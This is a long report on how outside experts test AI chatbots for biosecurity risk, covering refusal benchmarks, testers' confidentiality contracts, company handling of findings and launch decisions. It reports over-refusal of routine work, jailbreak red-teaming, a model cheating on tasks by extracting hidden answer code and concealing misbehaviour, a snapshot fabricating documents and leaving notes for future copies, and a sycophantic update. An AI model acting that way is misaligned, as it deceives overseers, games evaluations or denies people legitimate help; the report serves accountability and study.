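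Meta had an obvious interest in publishing a comparison in which its own product did best. But the prompts came from BioTIER, the test that Marshall and colleagues built at SecureBio, and SecureBio's own results ranked the three rival models in the same order. Gemini refused only 45.5% of prompts in SecureBio's results, an even smaller share than in Meta's.

Google may have been less strict because it considered its models less dangerous. In July 2026, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quoted Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, as saying that the models had not yet reached the company's critical level of capability. She added that Google would not launch a model at that level without suitable protections.

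BioTIER contains 398 prompts that a public chatbot should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. On 2 July they repeated the test on four of them, and three had changed considerably within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, mostly because of a new filter outside the model. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and that of Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, had fallen from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 still refused about 95%. Two months after the newspaper singled out Google's model, it was refusing more often than OpenAI's.

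Refusal rates don't measure uplift either. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was inaccurate or unusable. They also asked each question directly, so their results don't show how a model would respond to a user who persistently tried to trick it.

A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best on the dangerous prompts, at 96.4%, but it refused almost a quarter of the prompts it should have answered, mostly on borderline topics. Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) gave AI agents routine research tasks and tasks that concealed a biological hazard, and many of the agents refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue that raw refusal rates can rank models in the wrong order. Their test uses matched prompts that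 differ only in how risky the biology is.

An attacker can also choose a more permissive chatbot. The least strict model in Marshall and colleagues' study answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. Even the strictest model that anyone can download refused fewer than half of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of the downloadable ones in ability.

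This complicates the companies' defence that the information was available elsewhere. If "elsewhere" includes rival chatbots, each company can truthfully say its own product adds little, even when chatbots together add a lot.

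## What does a tester's contract allow them to say?

Relman described his test to The New York Times in some detail but would not name the product, citing his confidentiality agreement. Nobody has published that agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much of his account it allowed. The closest public guide is a set of contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 with its description of external testing. Their release is not evidence that OpenAI hired Relman.

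The excerpts forbid testers from publishing almost anything they learn in a pre-release test unless OpenAI agrees in writing. They are much less clear about whether testers may discuss public models or share general opinions.

### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI printed a publication clause, a confidentiality clause and a list of exceptions. These seem to come from more than one agreement. The tester is the "Supplier" in the two clauses, while the exceptions refer to a "Researcher", a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party". The exceptions also apply to "the foregoing", a passage that OpenAI left out. A contract with the confidentiality clause may therefore not give the tester these exceptions.

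The confidentiality clause covers:

- information about OpenAI, including its products, technology, customers and suppliers, that the tester obtains through the work;
- the "Supplier Work Product", which the excerpts don't define but which presumably means whatever the tester produces for OpenAI;
- the terms of the agreement itself.

The tester must keep all this "in strict confidence" and use it only to do the job. The clause does not cover information that is already public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show they already had, or that someone else was entitled to give them.

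A virologist's own notes and scores are therefore confidential, even if they contain nothing that OpenAI supplied. The terms are confidential too, so a tester can't show the contract to a journalist or colleague and ask what it permits. Read literally, the clause would even stop them from showing it to a lawyer, though the full contract may well allow that.

The publication clause lets testers use their work product for research, academic publication and teaching, as long as the use isn't commercial and doesn't disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission. They must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure. The confidentiality clause makes all work product confidential, so if both clauses are in the same contract, testers can't publish any of it without OpenAI's written permission.

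OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpts don't limit it to those grounds, require it to give reasons, or set a deadline for its answer. A slow answer could therefore prevent a tester from publishing a concern before a model launches.

The publication clause also makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential. These are models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish. A model therefore no longer counts as non-public if OpenAI releases it between the test and that date.

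Under the exceptions, information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. A researcher may also include information in a noncommercial research or academic publication if OpenAI approved it in writing, or if it came from a version that the public can use. A tester may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let the company take part in the proceeding. That exception may not protect someone who volunteers a warning to a government agency, although the law may protect some disclosures that a contract forbids. The excerpts contain no exception for a danger to the public.

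### Applying the clauses to four cases

If a tester gets a dangerous answer from a public model on an ordinary account while not working for OpenAI, the confidentiality clause probably doesn't apply, because they didn't get the answer through the job. OpenAI took a similar view in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's safety grades for AI companies, published by the Future of Life Institute. It said that outside testers may publish without approval if they test the released model independently. Esvelt probably had his conversation with ChatGPT outside his consulting work, in which case it would be in this category.

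Testers have less freedom to publish if OpenAI commissioned the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who could find a single prompt that would get all five of its biological safety questions answered. Participants had to keep every prompt, answer, finding and communication confidential. OpenAI now runs a similar programme for GPT-5.6, open to people who already have a ChatGPT account, and they also sign an NDA. Two people could therefore get the same answer from the same public model, but only the one who hadn't signed an NDA would be free to publish it. The exception for public versions might not help the one who had signed, because a newspaper article is unlikely to count as a "research or academic publication".

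The clearest case of a result that testers can't publish is an answer from a snapshot that OpenAI never releases, which stays confidential even after a different version launches. An answer from a helpful-only model also stays confidential, because the company does not intend to release that model. Testers are therefore least free to publish results from the tests that reveal most about what a model knows.

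If the tester's contract contains the two-year limit, the tester might eventually be free to disclose such an answer. OpenAI could still argue that the answer was a trade secret. That argument seems weaker for a reply about virology than for details of how OpenAI trained the model, but the excerpts don't make clear whether it would succeed. Two years is also a long time in this industry, since OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in about one.

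The contract is least clear about an answer from a version that OpenAI releases after the test. Once that exact version is public, it no longer meets the definition of a non-public model. The answer is still the tester's work product, though, so the publication clause still requires approval. The exception for public versions could remove that requirement, since the public can now use the version that gave the answer. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025, and again in 2026, that results from the pre-release period are under NDA or need prior approval. On that reading, the restriction depends on when the test took place, regardless of which version OpenAI later released.

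A tester may not know whether the released version is the same as the one they tested. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The model card summary did not mention them. Under wording like OpenAI's, a change of that size might make the tested version count as a separate, unreleased snapshot.

Testers might get round this by waiting for the launch and putting the same question to the public model. OpenAI's survey answers seem to allow it. But the confidentiality clause forbids testers to use confidential information for anything except the job, and remembering which question exposed a weakness might count as use. The exception for independently developed information covers only people who had no access to the confidential material, so a colleague who knew nothing of the test could rely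 on it, but the testers could not.

Opinions are harder to classify. A tester who says chatbots in general have weak safeguards, and supports this with published transcripts and system cards, reveals nothing confidential. If the same tester names OpenAI and relies on what they saw before release, they are probably revealing confidential information. The opinion might even be work product, since a company hires experts partly for their judgement.

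Relman's statement was between these two, because he criticised a company's safeguards without naming the company. Under OpenAI's wording, leaving out the name might protect an opinion like that, at least if listeners couldn't work out which company he meant. It would give less protection to his description of the chatbot's plan, because a non-public model's output is confidential whether or not the tester names its maker. His own contract may be worded differently, or the company may have given him permission, so this doesn't show that he broke his contract.

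Some testing organisations have their own rules about opinions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, tells its staff to base any comment about a developer only on public information. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company has a model close to managing a particular task. METR also warns them that saying they don't have access to something can reveal information. For example, if a listener knew that a tester had worked for one of three companies, two denials would identify the third.

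These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they sometimes require the best-informed people to argue as if they knew no more than anyone else. Their audience can't tell whether they are holding back something worse.

### What companies say testers may publish

The Future of Life Institute asks companies which publication terms applied to outside organisations that tested their models. These are the latest answers from five of them:

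| Company | Model and year of answer | Terms the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Testers may publish independent work on the released model freely, but need approval for pre-release results. OpenAI has the final say over its system card. |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction. Anthropic also writes its own summary. |
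| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Google DeepMind publishes a high-level summary and has the final say over it. |
| xAI | Grok 4, 2025 | Testers may publish after company review or possible redaction. |
| Z.ai, a Chinese developer | GLM-4.6, 2025 | Testers may publish without approval after release. In 2026, Z.ai reported no outside testing of its latest model. |

Google DeepMind's terms are the most restrictive of these, since the company did not report any arrangement for testers to publish their own findings. The Future of Life Institute found that for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company collected the testers' analyses and raw data, had its own experts rate the severity of the outputs, and wrote the reports internally. It didn't name the testers then, but in 2026 it named three of them, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. People can now contact those three with questions,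 though they may not be free to answer.

Anthropic reported the same terms in 2026 as in 2025. Those terms do not specify what happens if a tester objects to a redaction. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its terms may have changed.

OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. It said it lets testers check the facts in its summary of their work before publication, and it named SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute among the testers that had published independently. It also said some findings, including some from government testing, stay private because the testers prefer it.

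All these answers come from the companies and are about organisations, so an academic on an individual contract, such as Relman, may have had quite different terms.

Published reviews give some idea of how the terms work in practice. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so it could examine the company's argument that catastrophic risk from Claude automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The review shows that an outsider with confidential access to Anthropic's material can publish a negative verdict, although METR was reviewing an argument rather than testing an unreleased chatbot.

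For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report. A company could also leave the project without any announcement, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for publication. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

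METR also said that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to METR, and by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If an organisation in that position feels it has to be tactful, a consultant with two or three possible clients probably feels more pressure to be, whatever the contract says.

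### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, covered software and AI research, not biology, but METR explained what control OpenAI had over the text. METR worked under a "standard NDA", and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The two sides informally understood that the review was meant to catch confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR said the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

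The post that OpenAI approved reported problems with the model. METR caught the model cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating affected METR's main measurement, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It also reported that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour.

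Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave a similar account of its earlier report on GPT-5. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions or tone.

But METR also pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Without OpenAI's approval, METR could publish only the parts based on information that is now public. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

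There is no good reason to doubt METR's statement that the review changed nothing important, especially since METR volunteered the facts that make the arrangement look weak. But METR's overall conclusion suited OpenAI, because METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would have more reason to use its veto on a report that concluded a launch was unsafe. If it did, the public might never find out, because the blocked text would be confidential.

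### Why testers accept confidentiality

METR does not object to NDAs in principle. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and says it is "very reasonable" for developers to check a report for sensitive material before publication.

Companies would probably show testers much less if testers could publish whatever they saw. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards for GPT-5.5, the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' chains of thought. This access allowed the testers to test the safeguards more rigorously and find weaknesses more easily. The same material would be extremely useful to someone trying to get dangerous help from the public product.

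Regulators also accept confidentiality as a condition of access. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires companies to give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. In return, the evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The code also bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' permission. This is particularly important to biosecurity testers, whose questions can themselves be information hazards.

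To keep such material secret, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its answers. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

Letting the company review a draft can also prevent honest mistakes. A tester who saw an early version of a model may not know that the company has since fixed the problem, and an alarming report could then mislead people about the version they use.

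These are good reasons to withhold a pathogen's name, the design of a filter or a prompt that defeats it, but much weaker reasons to keep the contract's terms secret or to let a company stop a tester from saying only that its safeguards are inadequate. The company could reply that even this statement tells attackers which product to try. That is a fair argument for a delay while the company fixes the fault, but a much weaker one after it has had time to do so. OpenAI's excerpts contain no separate rule for such warnings, so a one-sentence conclusion needs the same written approval as a full transcript.

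## What happens to a tester's findings inside the company?

Testers can rarely publish a pre-release finding without approval, so its effect depends mostly on what the company's staff do with it. The staff have to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, change the safeguards and check that the change worked. The company then decides whether to launch the model and what to write in its system card. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, whose system cards describe enough of these steps to show where a finding can go unaddressed.

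### How long testers get, and with which version

The company chooses when outside testers start, how long they have and which snapshot of the model they test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that pre-release testers sometimes work under significant time constraints. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) give figures for several groups, including FAR.AI, an organisation that tests safeguards. SecureBio published its own figures for GPT-5.5.

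| Testers | Model | Time | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven biosecurity experts | ChatGPT Agent | 3 to 5 hours each | Off (helpful-only) |
| Two SecureBio virologists | ChatGPT Agent | About 10 hours | Off (helpful-only) |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours over two weeks | On |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours in one week | On |
| 19 red-teamers with PhDs in biology | GPT-5 | About 380 hours in total over 10 days | On, with a prototype monitor |
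| Three SecureBio scientists | GPT-5.5 | About 22 hours in total, within one week | Filters off, trained refusals on |

In its analysis of how an attack might unfold, OpenAI assumes that the attacker would use the model persistently for weeks or months. An expert who has a single afternoon can sample very little of that use. Having more testers helps, and more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, but that total covers every kind of risk, not just biological ones.

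Testers can also arrive too late. METR, which examined GPT-5 for three weeks, pointed out that if it had found significant risks, the best time to deal with them would already have passed. METR was looking at dangers that begin when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it. Late testing is less of a problem for biological misuse by the public, because safeguards added just before launch can still prevent it.

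The model sometimes changes during testing. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the model stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step that usually took about 15 seconds. It then scored lower than o3, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of ten questions. Testers can learn little from those scores about the product that people eventually used.

SecureBio tested two snapshots of GPT-5, a safeguarded one labelled 13 July and a helpful-only one labelled 26 July. GPT-5 launched on 7 August. The safeguarded snapshot scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the helpful-only one scored 37.7%. The gap could come from the training that removed the helpful-only snapshot's refusals or from other changes between the snapshots.

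Outsiders may have to rely on the company to tell them which snapshot of a model represents the version it will release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers several snapshots but gives results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for these tests, so they could not measure how often the model would refuse high-risk prompts with the filters on. SecureBio tested the safeguards after the model's limited release in June 2026 and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the strictest models.

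### What the expert panels concluded

In a survey afterwards, the seven experts who tried ChatGPT Agent rated its success on the tasks they attempted at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on knowledge questions but less well on tasks that required using software, possibly because of incomplete answers and technical faults.

The experts thought the model would be most useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. It might reduce days of their research to minutes. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model got some details wrong that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

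These comments are more informative than the 7.7, because the experts marked the answers themselves and OpenAI reported no comparison group. The survey also scored how much the model would help people at different skill levels. Those scores would be even more useful, but OpenAI summarised them only in words.

In a separate exercise, specialists from Signature Science, an organisation that works on biology and national security, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They rated none of the conversations "Critical". The model summarised published work well, but they found no significant advantage over existing resources for designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous.

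OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had shared its expert probing in the system cards for both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The GPT-5 card contains no scores from an expert panel, so readers can't tell how much the experts thought the model would help a novice. It does report that red-teamers who held or were studying for PhDs compared GPT-5 with o3 and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). That suggests a modest improvement in how the safeguarded model behaved.

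### Reproducing a problem and rating it

When someone reports a jailbreak after launch, OpenAI's staff may check that it works again and that the automated systems missed it. They can then repair the filters, update the tests and consider retraining the model. Staff may fail to reproduce a real problem because the model answers differently the second time, or because the company has since changed it. Reproduction can also show that a problem persists from one product to the next. Over four rounds of testing that began with o3, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, each able to defeat the safeguards on many different questions. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

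Staff then decide how serious the finding is. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent OpenAI 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and 69 others that they thought deserved a look. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, so at least 94 of the 110 "unsafe" submissions did not. A company needs some threshold, since red-teamers have good reason to report borderline answers. But OpenAI doesn't publish these thresholds, so outsiders can't judge whether it set them too high.

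Before launch, staff either fixed each of the 16 or decided on review that its content was allowed. OpenAI doesn't say how many it fixed and how many it allowed.

The number of findings fell even more steeply during OpenAI's review of GPT-5. The 19 biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks, most of which included some prohibited content. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for developing a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked those three. Participants in another campaign, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, submitted 277 reports. OpenAI sorted them into six groups and reviewed ten from each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two were grading errors. Sampling is a sensible way to handle so many reports, but OpenAI could have missed an unusually dangerous answer among the other 217.

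Google DeepMind kept even more of this judgement in-house for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its experts rated the severity of outside testers' findings, and its staff wrote the reports. In-house raters can apply one scale to all findings, which is useful when testers have different standards. But a tester who thinks an answer is more serious than the raters do has no report of their own in which to say so.

OpenAI left a much better record of the gpt-oss review, in which outside assessors criticised its retraining experiment. Their comments changed the final method. OpenAI recorded in its research paper and system card which recommendations it adopted, and it also explained why it rejected others, so readers can compare the assessors' advice with what the company did.

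Openness was easier in that case, because advice about an experiment is usually safer to publish than a conversation about a pathogen. Even so, OpenAI could have said, without helping an attacker, how many of the 16 ChatGPT Agent submissions it had fixed.

### Changing the safeguards and testing again

OpenAI patched ChatGPT Agent against all seven of the UK institute's attacks. When it published the system card, it still planned to share the updated system with the institute for more testing, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked.

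OpenAI launched GPT-5 before it had finished the repairs. The UK institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and on launch day OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched". FAR.AI had also reported weaknesses, some of which OpenAI planned to deal with after launch. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the UK institute's jailbreak would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. It had some evidence for this from a test with ChatGPT Agent, in which it ran two days of red-teamers' conversations through its enforcement process. Every active tester was flagged for review, and staff banned their accounts. But a ban comes after at least some of the conversation, so the user may already have a dangerous answer.

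OpenAI also reused ChatGPT Agent's filters for GPT-5 without measuring their accuracy again. In the earlier tests, the more sophisticated filter had caught about 84% of the dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult set. Outside testers did attack GPT-5 with a prototype of the monitoring in place. OpenAI is confident that the monitor would have blocked the three useful jailbreaks, but the system misses some difficult cases.

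A fix may also cover only one version of a model. After Anthropic changed Claude's filters for the agricultural threat that Esvelt described to The New York Times, an earlier version of Claude still gave details to the newspaper. Anthropic deliberately offered that version, reasoning that older models are less likely to provide harmful information.

That policy makes sense only if the new filter blocks dangerous information that the older model can't provide. Anthropic could have checked this by asking both models the questions that had prompted the fix.

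Relman also complained about this stage, saying that his client's new safeguards were insufficient. The New York Times does not report whether the company asked him to test the product again.

### Who decides to launch

At OpenAI, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the committee used an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that OpenAI considers unsafe to publish. The system cards mention no role for outside testers in these discussions, so the committee probably hears about most of their findings from staff, who could easily reduce a tester's strongest objection to one line in a report.

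The committee recommended treating both models as "High" in biology, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The experts' views seem to have had some influence. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, cited both the company's tests and "those of our experts" in calling the risk very real. He thought releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible."

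*Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, arguing that it was very unclear how OpenAI judged risk from test results, or which results would worry it. This matters especially to testers, who can't know in advance which findings would delay a launch.

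Bad test results sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It is unclear whether outside testers or biological results influenced the decision.

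A company can also put release dates ahead of warnings. In the same month, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that executives had told two worried employees that tests needed to move quickly so that models could come out on time. Those warnings were about computer security, but a biosecurity tester would be working under the same deadlines.

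### What reaches the system card

The company writes the system card and can make a result sound more reassuring than it was. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave people without a background in biosafety hour-long quizzes on two biological agents, with and without the safeguarded model. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and reasonably concluded that there wasn't one.

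Later in the same card, OpenAI summarized this result by saying that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". A reader could easily take that to mean the model made no real difference, but the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. OpenAI repeated the statement in the GPT-5 card, which doesn't describe a new quiz of this kind.

In its card for GPT-6.2, published in November 2026, OpenAI reports outside biological testing in very uneven detail. Two pandemic experts tested whether the model would suggest new threats. The passage that Turner quotes includes only two sentences from their internal report and omits the number of hours and attempts. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, but OpenAI chose which two sentences the public would see, and they were reassuring.

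The same card names another outside tester, Sequitur Research, and describes its test more fully. The model had to run a simulated laboratory project on harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, which included designing the experiment, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold yet for how much help of this kind would be concerning, so AI Lab Watch's complaint still holds for this test more than a year later.

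### What staff found after GPT-5's launch

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how OpenAI had handled biological risks from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the investigation found that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after release, but the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

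Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. Some received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) recounts that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", according to the newspaper's sources. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

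OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers users to law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger. It also said it tests its models before release, designs them to refuse harmful requests, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. These statements don't explain the lower rating, and neither The Decoder nor Pearl gives a reason for it.

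OpenAI may have had a good reason for the downgrade. It had called the original "High" rating precautionary, and later evidence might have shown that the model helped novices less than staff had feared. It is also unclear what the downgrade changed in practice. The public GPT-5 card still describes the "High" rating, even though OpenAI added a section on another subject in April 2026. But if the Journal's account is right, even employees who could see problems in the released product did not prevent the downgrade. An outside tester whose contract had ended would probably have had less influence.

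### The Preparedness team

Outside testers need someone in the company who will act on their findings. For SecureBio, this seems to have been OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. SecureBio thanked the team for the chance to test GPT-5.6 Sol.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the move as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, another AI-generated database entry, omits the denial, presents the closure as fact, and adds that other groups took over the team's duties.

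Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI kept a team with that name but moved much of its work elsewhere. The team's name matters less to testers than whether the people who read their reports still have the authority to delay a launch.

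## What can a tester do who thinks a launch is unsafe?

No AI company is known to have given an outside tester a veto over a launch. OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain no such right, and the terms that other companies report cover what testers may publish, not whether a model goes on sale. A tester who objects therefore has to persuade someone who can stop the launch, such as the company's leaders, its board or a government, or hope that publicity will do it.

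Four cases from 2022 to 2025 give some idea of how such attempts turn out, though they are an imperfect guide for biosecurity testers. Only two, Nathan Labenz's and Apollo Research's, involve outsiders who warned about a model's safety. In the other two, OpenAI's own staff had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, and artists leaked access to Sora, OpenAI's video tool, to protest their treatment.

### Arguing with the staff

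The least risky option for a tester is to keep pressing the people who commissioned the test, which breaks no contract and lets the tester keep their access. It works quite well for a specific fault that staff can reproduce. For example, OpenAI patched the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found in ChatGPT Agent. A company can much more easily overrule a tester who has only a general sense that something is wrong.

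In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Some testers had been more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release and later called the launch "the wrong call".

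The testers were employees, with better access to the decision-makers than any outsider has, and OpenAI still gave more weight to the numbers than to their judgement. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so none of its results could have supported their concerns. An outside virologist can easily end up in the same position, because the judgement that an answer would really help an attacker is also hard to turn into a score.

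OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches based on such judgements, even when user tests look good. It said it had always given weight to hands-on testing in red-teaming and high-level safety checks. Outside testers can cite this promise to the company, but OpenAI still decides whether their concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

### Going to the board

A tester who can't get a company's staff to act might reasonably go to the board next, since it can overrule or replace the chief executive. Labenz, an entrepreneur, tried this at OpenAI in 2022. He described the attempt in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay published in the newsletter of his podcast, Cognitive Revolution, days after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

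Labenz first got to use GPT-4 in August 2022, because his company was an OpenAI customer. He asked to join the red team, which had about 30 members, only half of them active by his account. He then tested the model unpaid for two months, working 80 hours a week. The first version would help with anything. When he posed as a radical opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked about killing large numbers of people.

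Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the bad. He also warned that the company did not have the model anywhere near under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. When he asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, OpenAI would not tell him. Friends in AI safety research suggested that he contact the board. The member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, although Labenz had been using it for more than two months.

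OpenAI soon removed Labenz from the red team, saying it had heard that he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". Another tester he had consulted had told the company. According to Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI staff then told the board member that Labenz could not be trusted, and she wrote to him that she would handle the matter internally.

This is Labenz's account, and even by that account OpenAI's stated reason was accurate, since he had discussed GPT-4 with friends outside the company before he approached the board. The case therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI punished him for going to the board. The weakness in this route is that a board member may check a complaint with the people it is about, as happened here.

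Labenz thought about going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but held off. Weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's safeguards worked far better than the ones he had tested, and he decided to give the company the benefit of the doubt. He kept quiet about one fault, that GPT-4 would help with targeted email fraud, until the 2023 essay. He said he didn't want to popularise a crime and was worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

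### Getting the objection into print

A tester who can't stop a launch can ask the company to publish the disagreement. The best precedent is the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of the model.

Apollo reported that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malicious programs. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it deceived so often that Apollo advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally".

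Anthropic printed that advice in Apollo's own words and replied that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It called the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It blamed most of the problem on the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Staff discovered that they had accidentally left the only set of examples containing such instructions out of the snapshot's training, though they did not think this was the sole cause. They also pointed out that the tests were artificial, since most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost".

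Anthropic retrained the model and released it without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It used similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company had not brought Apollo back, but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions.

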